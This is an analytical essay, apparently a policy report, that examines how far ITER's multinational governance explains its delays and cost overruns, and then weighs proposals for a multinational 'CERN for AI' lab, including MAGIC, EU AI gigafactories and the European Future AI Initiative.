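The central team also doesn't hold most of the contracts. It writes the specification and signs a "Procurement Arrangement" with the member's agency, which chooses and pays the manufacturer. A manufacturer that finds a problem therefore has to go through its agency to reach the engineers who control the design. The central team can monitor the work, but it can stop work or withhold payments only if the agency has agreed to give it those powers.

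The agency and the central team also have different incentives. A member gets a fixed credit for each component, whatever it costs. The member pays for any extra work from its own budget, while the central team has to make the parts fit together.

ITER's governance makes design changes slow. If a change raises a member's costs beyond a set threshold, the member can ask the Council for a remedy but must prove the extra cost. Under the draft rules, documents must reach members three weeks before a meeting. Between meetings, the Council can decide in writing within 30 days, but only if no member objects. A disputed change that misses one meeting may have to wait six months for the next. A package can move from one member to another only if both consent.

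The treaty requires the ITER Organization to appoint staff on their qualifications while "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts" in relation to members' contributions. A manager who needs a welding specialist quickly may have to consider which members are short of posts. Senior appointments are even more political because the Council makes them. To win the site for France, Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's share of the cost justified.

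Finally, the members cannot expel a member for late delivery. An agency in difficulty has to agree a recovery plan with the director-general or, if they can't agree, pay the ITER Organization to buy the component. No court can enforce this remedy automatically. Disputes go to consultation and then mediation, and to arbitration only if both sides agree. According to ITER's annual report for 2023, the new schedule "critically depends" on members delivering good components on time. A private company can drop a supplier, though switching could also take years if only one factory has learned to make the component.

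### The misshapen sectors and the cracked pipes

In late 2022, ITER disclosed two sets of defects that show how responsibility works under this structure. One was in the sectors of the steel vacuum vessel, and the other was in the thermal shields, silver-plated panels that keep the vessel's heat away from the very cold magnets.

South Korea and Europe make the vessel sectors. The negotiators originally gave Europe 80% of the work by value, but South Korea ended up responsible for four of the nine sectors, according to ITER's *Where are we at?*. The manufacturers weld each sector together from four segments, and welding warps steel. The edges of the first three sectors to arrive were out of place, by up to two centimetres according to Nuclear Engineering International.

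The Spanish company ENSA has the contract to weld the nine sectors into a ring with automated tools, which need accurately shaped edges. Some of the tools would have hit the steel around the joint on the sectors as delivered. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, a conference paper by ITER staff (Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues), reviews both defects and concludes that manufacturers should machine the edges last, after all the other welding.

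The companies that made the sectors worked for a different customer from the company that would later have to join them. A single contractor for both jobs would have had a stronger reason to check the edges early. But giving the whole job to either member would probably not have prevented the problem, which affects both the Korean and the European sectors because their manufacturers used the same welding techniques.

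The cracked pipes are harder to blame on shared manufacturing, because South Korea supplied all the thermal shields. Helium flows through about 23 kilometres of pipe welded to the shield panels. Before plating the panels with silver, the manufacturer cleaned them with hydrochloric acid, which left traces of chlorine in tiny pockets near the welds. The chlorine slowly corroded metal already stressed by bending and welding. ITER's *Key components to be repaired* attributes this mainly to a weakness in the design of the pipe attachment, which made it impossible to wash out all the residue.

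Under the negotiators' rules, the ITER Organization controlled the design and had to verify quality, while the Korean agency had to make sure that its supplier met the requirements. Neither caught the design flaw. During the repairs, engineers also found that the silver on some panels was only a few micrometres thick, when the specification required more than five. The thin silver is better evidence of weak checking than an unexpected crack, because the silver had a specification to check it against.

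Tests first showed a leak in November 2021, in a component that had been on site for a year and a half. Noh and colleagues write that three leaks were found in December. In May 2022 a preliminary analysis attributed the leaks to corrosion. The same month, crews lowered the first complete module into the assembly pit. The three leaks were in panels for other sectors, all in the part around the vessel's side openings, so engineers could still hope that the problem was local. ITER's official target for first plasma was still 2025.

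In September 2022 engineers found shallower cracks in pipes elsewhere, and ITER stopped assembling modules. Only three of the 27 panels had leaked, but Barabaschi, the director-general, called this "a red alarm" (World Nuclear News, *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels*). Once the machine was running, engineers would be unable to reach a leaking pipe between the vessel and the magnets.

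Managers had originally planned to correct the vessel's edges inside the pit, but they decided to remove the module because nobody could replace the pipes there. Noh and colleagues write that ITER expected dismantling to delay the project by about three years and chose it anyway, to avoid a larger risk later. Crews lifted the 1,350-tonne module out in July 2023 and took about six months to dismantle it. An Italian consortium began rebuilding the edges, and an Indian company took two sets of shields. The worst sector needed about 400 kilograms of added metal, and by ITER's count, 20 months passed between the end of work on it and the point when assembly could resume. Module assembly as a whole restarted in September 2024.

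Laboratory work that any owner would have needed took up most of the ten months between the first leak and the discovery of cracks elsewhere. The documents describe no Council dispute that delayed the decision to dismantle, and Barabaschi, who had taken over only that autumn, announced it within about two months. Governance more plausibly contributed to the delay earlier, when the design and components passed through several organisations and none of them prevented the faults.

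### What outside reviewers found

The treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the third assessment, in 2013. The Council restricted its circulation, but the *New Yorker* published a leaked summary warning that the project "could drift out of control", according to *Turmoil at ITER continues* in Physics Today.

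Science (2014) reports that Madia's team found that political considerations often swayed the Council's votes, and that the Council acted only on unanimous decisions, which had a devastating effect on cost and schedule. But the treaty allows majority votes on most routine matters, so the members were using a slower process than their own rules required. Better voting rules alone might not have helped, because governments that have to work together for decades are reluctant to outvote one another.

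**The central team and the agencies.** When conflicts arose, the agencies sometimes bypassed the central managers and pressured them through the Council. Robert Iotti, who then chaired the Council, called this antagonism "one of the biggest problems". Work on the reactor's foundations stopped for eight months from June 2013, after disputes over the design.

**Staff.** The assessment found the management inflexible and top-heavy, partly because staff nationalities had to reflect the members' funding. It recommended removing a layer of managers and speeding up the replacement of the director-general, Osamu Motojima. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told *Science* that he met daily with a group of Japanese aides outside the normal management structure. The treaty did not require him to work this way.

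**Schedule and cost control.** Madia's team called for a realistic schedule, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American fusion group. The US Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Energy's estimates of American spending were mostly sound. The department still could not use them as a fixed budget, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule. IPPLM's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER* reports that, according to one of ITER's directors, the project met 92% of its milestones for the most critical components in the year to August 2013, but only 52% of all component milestones.

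Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, had similar problems. The consultancy Ernst & Young called the agency's decision-making "cumbersome" and judged that it had not been ready when it became independent in 2007 (Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013)). In April 2014 the agency estimated that construction was running at least 30 months late, according to a European Parliament summary of an audit by the European Court of Auditors. The auditors noted that the agency had no system for regularly tracking cost overruns on individual contracts. Part of ITER's weakness was therefore within its largest member, and a better treaty among the seven members would not have fixed it.

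The Council unanimously agreed in February 2014 to act on every recommendation, and ITER had a new director-general a year later. Fusion for Energy's head resigned in November 2014, and Barabaschi took over there for a time. These changes did not fix everything. When ITER's chief scientist explained the latest schedule in Paris (Becoulet (2025), in *The ITER project progress*), he still listed "unrealistic plans" among the reasons for it, along with late deliveries, quality problems, the regulator and the pandemic.

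The Madia assessment is good evidence that ITER's structure slowed the project. It deserves the most weight because the treaty gives the assessor full access to ITER's staff and records. Neither *Science* nor *Physics Today* reports an estimate from the assessment of how many months of delay each feature caused.

### Why nobody can state the total cost

The members measure their contributions in ITER units of account. A thousand units (1 kIUA) equals one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. The negotiators valued the American central solenoid magnet, for example, at 39.6 kIUA. The United States earns that credit when it delivers the magnet, no matter how much it spends to build it.

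This credit system keeps the shares fair without anyone having to compare wages, exchange rates and accounting rules in seven economies, and it makes each member bear its own overruns. But the credits don't add up to what the members actually spend. Calculating that total would require every agency's actual costs, converted into one currency at one year's prices. In 2014 Europe's agency had no proper system for collecting such figures.

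The main public estimates therefore count different things:

| Date | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 3,578 kIUA, or $3.6 billion in 1989 dollars | Agreed value of components, staff and research during construction, before a possible 10% reserve |
| 2006 | €5 billion | Construction over ten years, as announced when the members signed |
| 2014 | At least €16 billion | Estimated cost across all members |
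| 2022 | €20 billion | A round press figure for the whole project |
| Since Baseline 2024 | €4.2 billion more | The European Union's extra contribution only |

The €5 billion comes from *ITER parties sign agreement* by CORDIS, a European Union news service, and the €16 billion from *Science*. The 2022 figure is from the headline of NucNet's *€20 Billion Project Faces Delays as Defects Found* (2022). Nuclear Engineering International reports the last figure and attributes it to the European Court of Auditors. If the other members' costs rose in proportion to their shares, Europe's extra €4.2 billion would imply about €9 billion for all members together. That is a guess, because the shares are based on the agreed value, not on what each member spends.

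The first and third rows use prices 25 years apart, so comparing them without adjusting for inflation overstates the overrun. The tripling of the estimate since 2006, reported in *Science*, is a closer like-for-like comparison.

The construction figures exclude the cost of running the machine. The negotiators estimated that at 188 kIUA a year for 20 years, or 3,760 kIUA, slightly more than the value of construction. Europe's share falls to 34% during operation, and the members must also pay to shut down and dismantle the machine.

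### What the members got in return

"Inefficiencies were built in with the full consent of the parties," Iotti told *Science*. The members had reason to consent, because paying in components lets a government spend most of its contribution in its own factories, which is easier to defend at home than sending cash to France. Such benefits were also important in the bargaining over the site. France and Japan were deadlocked at the end of 2003, and the members did not settle on France until June 2005. Besides the staff posts, Europe gave Japanese companies contracts worth about 10% of the construction cost, and Europe and Japan each put €339 million into joint research in Japan. Europe would have had much less to offer if every contract had to go to the cheapest supplier.

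Sharing the work also spread skills among the members, as they intended. Barabaschi reports that 13 suppliers and more than 30 subcontractors turned superconducting wire into over 2,000 kilometres of finished cable for the main magnets and the central solenoid. Six of the seven members helped make the magnets, which took about 17 years and were completed in 2025. The treaty also obliges members to license their ITER inventions to one another, free of charge, for publicly funded fusion research. A single contractor might have built the magnets sooner, but most members would have learned much less about making them.

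The strongest defence of ITER's governance is that the project still has all seven members. The United States left once before the treaty, and according to *Science* it threatened more than once to stop paying. Under the treaty, no member could withdraw for the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost. A member halfway through making a unique component also has factories and jobs that depend on finishing it. In December 2025 the Council cited on-schedule deliveries as a sign of every member's support, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

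Russia has been the hardest test of this. It was still a member of ITER in September 2026 despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) describes Brussels as caught between its tensions with Russia and its reliance on Russian expertise and technology. Russia has made one of the large ring-shaped magnets, and it supplies parts of the divertor and some of the microwave heating equipment. The treaty has no procedure for expelling Russia, and if Russia left, another member would have to learn to make whatever it had not delivered.

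## How much of ITER's delay governance explains

Madia's team found that ITER's structure slowed the project, but nobody has published an estimate of how many years it added. Blaming governance for a year of delay means claiming that different governance would have saved that year. Such claims are easier to test by comparing ITER with two hypothetical projects, one in which a single government builds the same machine from the 2001 design and one in which the same seven members build a much smaller machine under the same treaty. Neither project exists, so the evidence has to come from the timing of ITER's delays, other large fusion machines, and ITER's record since 2022, when its managers changed how they worked but the treaty stayed the same.

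### What happened before 2016 and after

ITER's schedule slipped in two big steps. In 2016, first plasma moved back seven years, from 2018 to 2025. In the 2024 baseline, D-T operation moved back four years, from 2035 to 2039.

Several events often blamed for ITER's delays came too late to explain the 2016 delay. The pandemic began in 2020, tests found the first leaking pipe in late 2021, the French regulator put a hold on assembly in January 2022, and the 2024 plan changed the wall material. The possible causes of the earlier seven years of delay are the size of the machine, the novelty of its parts, the superconductor its designers had to use, and governance. Madia's assessment and the eight-month stop on the foundations both date from the middle of that period.

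ITER was also going to miss its December 2025 target for first plasma before anything cracked. Europe's five sectors of the vacuum vessel took 16 years and more than two million hours of work, according to OKDIARIO's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026). The last one arrived on 2 October 2026, and ITER can't make plasma until the vessel is complete. The pandemic probably explains some of this lateness, and the factories had less reason to hurry once assembly stopped in 2022. But the members had already moved two of Europe's sectors to South Korea in 2016, as World Nuclear News reported, which also shows that they could reassign work under the treaty when they agreed to.

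### What a single owner would still have faced

A single government building ITER would have needed the same large plasma, because niobium-tin magnets could not produce a stronger field. It would also have had to wait for wire makers to expand niobium-tin production severalfold. Some of the magnets are up to 24 metres across, too wide for public roads, so Europe built a factory on the ITER site to make them, as Barabaschi describes.

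One owner could have used fewer factories, but ITER's magnets give a reason to doubt that this would have saved much time. Europe and Japan split the D-shaped main coils among five suppliers, and in Europe three suppliers each handled a different phase of production. A single American supplier managed the whole production cycle for the central solenoid. In June 2024 the American Nuclear Society reported that all the main coils were finished, but only four of the solenoid's six modules had reached the site. The solenoid goes into the machine later, so its maker was under less pressure, and the comparison doesn't prove that splitting work is harmless. But it is evidence against splitting being the main reason the magnets took 17 years.

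A single owner would probably have started sooner, though. The parties approved ITER's design in 2001 but didn't sign the agreement until 2006, after a long dispute over the site. Measures of ITER's slippage leave out those five years because the 2018 target was set later. Those years still matter in a race against other machines, and they are probably the clearest delay caused by having several governments in charge, although even one government would have needed some of that time to approve the funding.

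### The regulator, the pandemic and the tungsten wall

The French nuclear regulator, ASN (part of a merged body called ASNR since 2025), must give permission before certain stages of construction begin. ITER applied in February 2021 to start assembling the tokamak inside its cryostat. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) refused. Its reasons included:

- radiation maps that did not show how ITER would limit workers' exposure;
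- an unfinished design for the radiation shielding, whose weight affects the concrete slab under the tokamak;
- a model of the slab that left out recent design changes, and places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings;
- misshapen edges on the first two vessel sectors, which put the planned welding methods in doubt.

ASN had been asking about the slab since at least 2014, when it let ITER pour the concrete but asked for a complete account of the loads before any heavy equipment went in. It would have sent much the same letter to a single owner whose design was still changing in 2022.

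The letter also urged ITER not to do anything with the misshapen sectors that would be hard to reverse. Four months later, crews lowered a module built around one of them into the pit, and 14 months after that they had to lift it out. ASN reported that its 2022 inspections had revealed "a lack of safety culture" in the handling of some manufacturing defects. ITER's managers made the decision to lower the module, but the Council still officially expected first plasma in 2025, which can't have encouraged them to wait.

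The hold has caused little delay so far. It covers joining the vessel, and ITER has kept placing modules in the pit. Crews now plan to weld all nine sectors together once every module is in position, so they couldn't start before 2027 even without the hold. The hold could cause delays after that. ASNR reported that ITER planned to submit a new application in 2026, and the legal time limit for examining the first one was a year. If ITER applied at the end of 2026 and the regulator took a full year, permission would come about six months after the last module is due.

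The pandemic's share is harder to measure. By the end of 2021, ITER had abandoned its 2025 target but still hadn't given the regulator a schedule that accounted for Covid-19. The worst disruption lasted about two years, and ITER's factories and site kept working through much of it, so the pandemic probably caused less than half of the four-year delay to D-T operation. Some of that delay would have happened under any owner, though a project that ships parts between three continents was more exposed than CFS, whose magnet test stayed on schedule.

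ITER's inner wall was going to be beryllium. Engineers then realized that melted beryllium could bridge the gaps between panels during a disruption, and that the resulting electromagnetic forces could break components. Beryllium is also toxic, wears away quickly and traps tritium. Tungsten avoids most of these problems, but a plasma tolerates only about a thousandth as much tungsten as beryllium. Switching to tungsten therefore required extra microwave heating and a system for coating the wall with boron. Engineers also had to redesign every wall panel to fit the supporting blocks, more than half of which were already finished.

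The change to tungsten added cost and work, but most of the redesign overlapped with the repairs, and the temporary wall lets research start before the final one is ready. The change therefore probably did not delay the start of research much. It may account for some of the delay to D-T operation, but Barabaschi does not say how much. The reasons for the change are physical, so they would apply to any owner.

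### Fusion machines with one owner and with several

JET is the best evidence that a multinational project can be on time. European governments set it up as a joint undertaking in 1978, after about two years of deadlock over whether to build it in England or Germany. It made its first plasma in June 1983, on schedule and close to its budget. The partners contributed money, and a central team placed the contracts. JET also used copper coils, a mature technology, so the way its members paid can't fully explain why it was on time.

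JT-60SA is the closest example of ITER's members building a smaller machine together. The European Union and Japan agreed on it in 2007, as part of the bargain over ITER's site, and each supplied finished components. They aimed for a first plasma in about 2016 and got one in October 2023. An insulation fault in the magnet system, found during testing in 2021, caused more than two years of the delay. Because two partners are easier to coordinate than seven, JT-60SA is better evidence about in-kind supply than about governance by the ITER Council.

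The national projects did badly too. In the United States, the National Ignition Facility was six years behind schedule by 2000 and expected to cost $3.3 billion, according to GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000). The project manager had little relevant experience. GAO held the Department of Energy, the laboratory and the University of California, which ran the laboratory, all responsible, and found that each lacked the skills to oversee the work. So a single country can also divide a project among bodies that fail to check one another. The facility was completed in early 2009 for $3.5 billion, $1.4 billion above the 1997 estimate, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010).

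Wendelstein 7-X, a stellarator with superconducting coils, belongs to Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, with some European funding. The institute expected to finish it in about 2006 and produced its first plasma in December 2015. The cost roughly doubled, to around €1 billion including staff.

The US Department of Energy cancelled Princeton's National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX) before it ever ran, after spending about $92 million. Its approved cost was $102 million and its completion date was July 2009, according to the government's statement on the decision, *Future of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL)* (Orbach, 2008). By spring 2008 a review put the cost at $170 million and the start in 2013, and found even those numbers not credible, according to Physics Today's *US stellarator aborted*. Princeton University's *PPPL to phase out compact stellarator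 experiment, upgrade spherical torus program* (2008) attributes the problems to the complex and precise assembly of a first-of-its-kind machine, which is also ITER's explanation for its own troubles.

The table compares how long each project was meant to take with how long it took.

| Project | Owner | Planned | Finished | Actual ÷ planned time | Cost against plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET | European governments, paying in money | 1978–1983 | 1983 | 1.0 | Close to budget |
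| JT-60SA | EU and Japan, mostly in kind | 2007–2016 | 2023 | 1.8 | Hard to compare |
| National Ignition Facility | United States | 1997–2002 | 2009 | 2.4 | +67% |
| Wendelstein 7-X | Germany | 1996–2006 | 2015 | 1.9 | About double |
| NCSX | United States | 2003–2009 | Cancelled; 2013 forecast | 1.7 | +67% forecast |
| ITER | Seven members, mostly in kind | 2007–2018 | 2034 forecast | 2.5 | Estimate tripled by 2014 |

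On average, the three national projects took, or would have taken, twice as long as planned. If a single-owner ITER had done the same, its planned 11 years would have become 22, and it would have started in about 2029. ITER is now due to start in 2034, which leaves five years of the 16-year delay for governance.

Even five years may be too much to attribute to governance, because the machine that starts in 2034 will be far more complete than the one planned for 2018. Adding the seven-year delay of 2016 to the four-year delay in D-T operation gives a fairer total of 11 years, which matches the prediction from the national average and leaves nothing for governance to explain. But if a single-owner ITER had been delayed only as much as NCSX was forecast to be, governance could account for four to nine years. Three projects can't settle the matter, and people remember them partly because they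 went wrong, which may make governance's share look too small. All three were also smaller than ITER, which pushes the estimate the other way.

The record of national projects also leaves out some failures. The Department of Energy was able to cancel NCSX, and most lists of late machines omit cancelled ones. ITER's treaty makes cancellation very hard, so ITER stays on those lists and its delay keeps growing.

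A much larger sample supports the same conclusion. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and the journalist Dan Gardner, covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, of which only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Nuclear power plants overran their budgets by 120% on average. More than half overran by at least 50%, and those plants averaged an overrun of about 200%. ITER's cost estimate tripled between 2006 and 2014, also an overrun of about 200%, or somewhat less after inflation. ITER therefore looks like a typical bad nuclear project, even though most nuclear plants have a single utility or state in charge.

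Solar farms overran by only 1% on average. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute this to repetition, since builders get better as they install thousands of identical panels, while a nuclear plant is close to a one-off. Little of ITER's work repeats, but its crews must assemble nine similar modules.

### Why the assembly of the vessel sped up

Barabaschi started a reform programme soon after he became director-general in 2022. It simplified management, put more weight on quality control and reporting, and produced the new baseline. He reorganised the staff, renegotiated major contracts and worked to regain the regulator's trust. Since January 2024, managers have checked every month how the value of finished work compares with the plan.

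The time to assemble a module has fallen from 18 months before the stoppage to about 5.3 for the latest one. Most of the gain came with module 7, the first after the 2024 restart, which took 7.4 months from the sector's arrival in the assembly tool to its landing in the pit. Module 4 took 5.5 months, according to ITER's *Small steps, big results*. Crews can prepare two modules at a time, so seven landed in under 20 months, an average of one every 3.3 months. That is slightly slower than the "every two to three months" that the head of construction promised in ITER's *Today’s achievement, tomorrow’s “routine”*.

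ITER's project leader for module assembly credits the gains partly to a learning curve, and practice does explain the later ones. Counting the 2021 attempt as the first module, assembly time fell from 7.4 months for the second to 5.3 for the eighth. That is about 15% for each doubling of the number built, an ordinary rate for factory work. At that rate, the second module would have taken about 15 months, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the biggest improvement, from 18 months for the first module to 7.4 for the second. ITER's accounts also mention better tools, simpler work organisation and assembly documents that staff rechecked during the repairs. The pandemic was also over. Nobody has separated these effects.

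The treaty, the seven members, their cost shares and the supply of parts in kind all stayed the same. So the treaty did not force ITER to take 18 months over a module, and it gave a director-general enough power to do much better. This is good evidence that management mattered a great deal.

The faster assembly is weaker evidence that the treaty didn't matter. Assembly stopped in 2022 because parts were defective, and repairs to the thermal shields and the sector edges continued into 2026. Any restart after a stop like that looks like a recovery, whoever is in charge. Assembly is also the stage most like a single-owner project, because it happens on one site, under the central team, with one main contractor, a consortium led by the Chinese nuclear engineering company CNPE. The agencies' split contracts and slow design changes caused delays earlier, in design and manufacture, so the faster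 assembly can't show how long those delays were.

Most of the praise for the reforms comes from ITER itself. ASNR, the regulator, inspected ITER five times in 2025 and found that it had not finished reorganising its safety work and was not adequately accounting for the many technical changes under way. But ASNR has also accommodated ITER by agreeing in April 2026 to exempt the vessel from European rules on pressure equipment, which the Council expects to save time and money.

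### Is ITER really six months early?

The claim is true of one part of the project. ITER (2026) said in July that the last module, due in December 2027 under the baseline, should now be in place by mid-2027. Module assembly is on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible finishing date, so finishing it early could bring forward the end of the project. The work was three weeks ahead of schedule when the first module was put in place in April 2025, and about six months ahead by July 2026. In November, 观察者网's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) still reported a six-month lead.

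The project as a whole is much closer to its plan. By the end of June 2026, ITER had reached 192 of its top-level milestones against 188 planned, according to ITER's *Managing ITER's progress* (2026). The plan called for about six a month from January 2024, so four extra milestones are a lead of less than three weeks. This figure is rough because milestones vary in size, but it is well under six months. Research is still due to start in 2034 and D-T operation in 2039, and a slow decision on welding could use up the lead in module assembly.

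### How the delay divides between the causes

The table sets out how much of each delay the causes can plausibly bear. The judgements are rough, and several of the causes overlap.

| Cause | First plasma, 2018 to 2025 | D-T operation, 2035 to 2039 | Would a single owner have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, new kinds of parts, niobium-tin magnets | Large | Large, mainly through the defects | No |
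| Shared governance | Large | Some, through weak checks between organisations | Mostly |
| Poor management and unrealistic plans | Some | Large | Only with better managers |
| Regulator's hold | None | Little so far | No |
| Pandemic | None | Probably under two years | No |
| Tungsten wall | None | Little or some | No |

The case for blaming governance is strongest for the seven-year delay of 2016. Reviewers at the time found that the Council and the agencies were slowing the work, and the later shocks had not yet happened. But part of that delay came from the difficulty of building the machine, which needed a new wire industry and factories built for single components. The comparison projects suggest that governance added between zero and about five years to ITER's construction, and Madia's findings make zero very unlikely. A few years is a reasonable guess, on top of the years of negotiation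 before construction began.

If a single government had set out to build the same machine in 2007, it would probably still have been about a decade late. It might have finished a few years before ITER, but SPARC and BEST would still be on course to reach a Q above 1 first, because they are smaller machines and their designers started 20 years later. Sharing control delayed ITER, but by less than the choice of machine did, so the second premise of the argument against a multinational AI lab is partly true.

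## Proposals for a multinational AI lab

Sharing control probably delayed ITER by a few years, but a multinational AI lab would face the same delay only if its members shared control similarly. Most people who propose one call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and CERN works quite differently from ITER. Its member states pay mostly in money, roughly in proportion to their national income, and the laboratory designs its own accelerators and places most of the contracts for them. Each state has one vote on CERN's council, and a simple majority decides most questions.

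The label gives little information about what the AI version would do, though. *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), a paper from the American policy institute RAND, reviews the overlapping and competing descriptions and sorts them into five concepts. It proposes judging each concept with Porter's five forces, a business-school tool for assessing a market. The forces are rivalry among existing companies, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

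The results of applying the tool depend heavily on the lab's purpose. A lab that offered its own AI models would have strong rivals, would buy its chips from a few suppliers, and would have to win over customers who can download other models for free. A lab that only studied the safety of other people's models would hardly be in a market, and its main worry would be whether companies gave it access.

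### Four bodies under one name

The proposals differ most in what they would mean for private AI companies. This table uses a simpler division than RAND's five concepts.

| Kind of body | What it would do | Private AI companies would be | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing | Give researchers and companies access to large numbers of chips | Users and suppliers | The EU's planned AI gigafactories |
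| Joint safety research | Study the risks of advanced models, including ones that companies built | Sources of models to study | The "AI Safety Project" (2023) |
| Competing frontier lab | Train models near the highest general capability available | Rivals, and sometimes partners | The Centre for Future Generations' design |
| Lab with a sole right | Build the most advanced systems while a treaty bans everyone else from doing so | Shut out of the most advanced work | MAGIC (2023) |

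The argument from ITER applies directly only to the competing lab, which could spend years on negotiations while companies moved ahead. A delay in opening a shared data centre would inconvenience its users, but they could rent chips elsewhere in the meantime. Only developers that broke the treaty could overtake a lab with exclusive rights, so its success would depend on whether others obeyed the ban.

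A lab with a sole right would also need both the United States and China as members, because a ban that left out either would not stop the companies most likely to break it. Any other country that could host a large data centre would have to join too. Like ITER's members, they would be rivals with very different interests. A competing lab can start with a few governments that already work together.

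### The main proposals

**MAGIC.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would fund it together, keep it highly secure, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development. Private companies could still build narrow AI systems for particular tasks. The paper leaves aside whether governments would agree to the moratorium and what rules would enforce it, so MAGIC is more a goal than a plan for an organisation.

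*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares several possible bodies, including an AI Safety Project modelled on ITER and CERN. The project would bring leading researchers together with a great deal of computing and engineering support, and AI companies would give it access to their models. It would match the scale of ITER and CERN, with governments pooling more than any one of them would spend alone. The proposal does not appear to involve splitting the manufacture of parts between countries, which slowed ITER. Ho and colleagues worried more that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models.

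*Building CERN for AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in Europe. EU countries would form its core, and other friendly states could join. It would do some research in-house and fund outside teams through programme directors with wide freedom to choose projects, an approach taken from the American defence research agency DARPA. Companies would be both partners and competitors. The think tank put the cost at about €30 to €35 billion over the first three years, mostly for computing.

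**"Airbus for AI".** This 2025 proposal is named after the European aircraft maker. Middle powers, meaning countries with strong economies but no leading AI company, would back a joint enterprise whose models could compete with American and Chinese ones. Private firms would be part of the enterprise, whereas at CERN they are outside contractors.

Airbus, a precedent for a multinational AI lab, began with a structure much like ITER's. The partners divided the aircraft between countries, with wings from Britain, much of the fuselage from Germany and the tail from Spain, and crews put the sections together in Toulouse. Airbus was already catching up with Boeing by the time the partners merged into a single company, about 30 years after they began, so dividing work by country does not doom a project. But Airbus built the same aircraft hundreds of times for airlines that would buy from Boeing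 if it delivered late, while ITER is building one machine and has no customers.

**The Oxford blueprint.** *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford's AI governance programme, is aimed at countries that are strong in AI but well behind the United States and China. By pooling chips, money and researchers, they could develop advanced models that they control jointly and depend less on foreign companies. The "Airbus for AI" proposal has the same aim. Both would bring more countries into the AI race as competitors to the leading private labs, whereas MAGIC is meant to end the race.

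### Shared computing in the European Union

EUbusiness reports that when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the InvestAI fund, she described a public-private partnership for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training AI models, as "akin to a CERN for AI". The comparison fits loosely at best, because CERN runs research programmes, while a data centre mainly provides computing for other people's.

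The EU's plan has grown from four AI gigafactories to seven. According to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, four projects could each receive up to €500 million from the EU and three larger ones up to €1 billion each, for a total of €5 billion if all receive the maximum. The tender closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. Facilities should be running within 18 months of signing their contracts, so probably not before the second half of 2028. The bidders are consortia of technology companies, cloud providers, investors and public bodies. They compete for whole sites, so countries don't have to negotiate how to divide one data centre.

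A smaller scheme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), pools resources for scientists who use AI. Companies and foundations pledge models, computing, data or training, and the Commission reviews the scheme annually. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that the first contributors include Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. CERN has joined the French company Mistral under the scheme to develop what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics.

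### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to build a large European model, and on 19 June it chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn. *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026) reports that the model must have more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), work in all 24 official EU languages and be openly available. *Sovereign Compute* (AI Central, 2026), a newsletter article, adds that the winner had to commit to complying with the EU's AI Act.

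The prize lets EUROPA use up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the European network of shared supercomputers, for one year. Domyn also has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and its partners include Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026).

If Domyn devotes its cluster to the project, its own chips will probably supply more of the computing than the public prize. The prize's 2.5% share of EuroHPC would match Domyn's 5,760 chips only if the whole network had about 230,000 chips of similar power. The network is probably well short of that, since JUPITER, the German machine that is Europe's largest supercomputer, has about 24,000 chips of an earlier generation.

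The size requirement is also a weak test of the model's quality. A German blog post, *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, lists a 355-billion-parameter model among Domyn's earlier work, so the required 400 billion is only 13% more. The new model will use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network handles each request, so its total parameter count overstates the computing behind each answer. A contract that specified performance on independent tests would have given Domyn a harder target.

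Several countries fund EuroHPC together, but one company, Domyn, leads EUROPA, and the Commission chose it in four months. EUROPA is therefore not a multinational AI lab in the sense of the argument from ITER. National interests still affect the project through its 24 languages. ITER's members each wanted a share of the manufacturing, whereas under the Grand Challenge each EU country gets a model that works in its own language, whoever builds it. That may add to the work of collecting and testing data, especially for the smaller languages, but Domyn doesn't have to wait for 24 suppliers.

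### The European Future AI Initiative

The closest thing to a real multinational AI lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026 in Paris. The Élysée's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research lab for projects that are too long-term for private investors and need more computing power than universities can provide.

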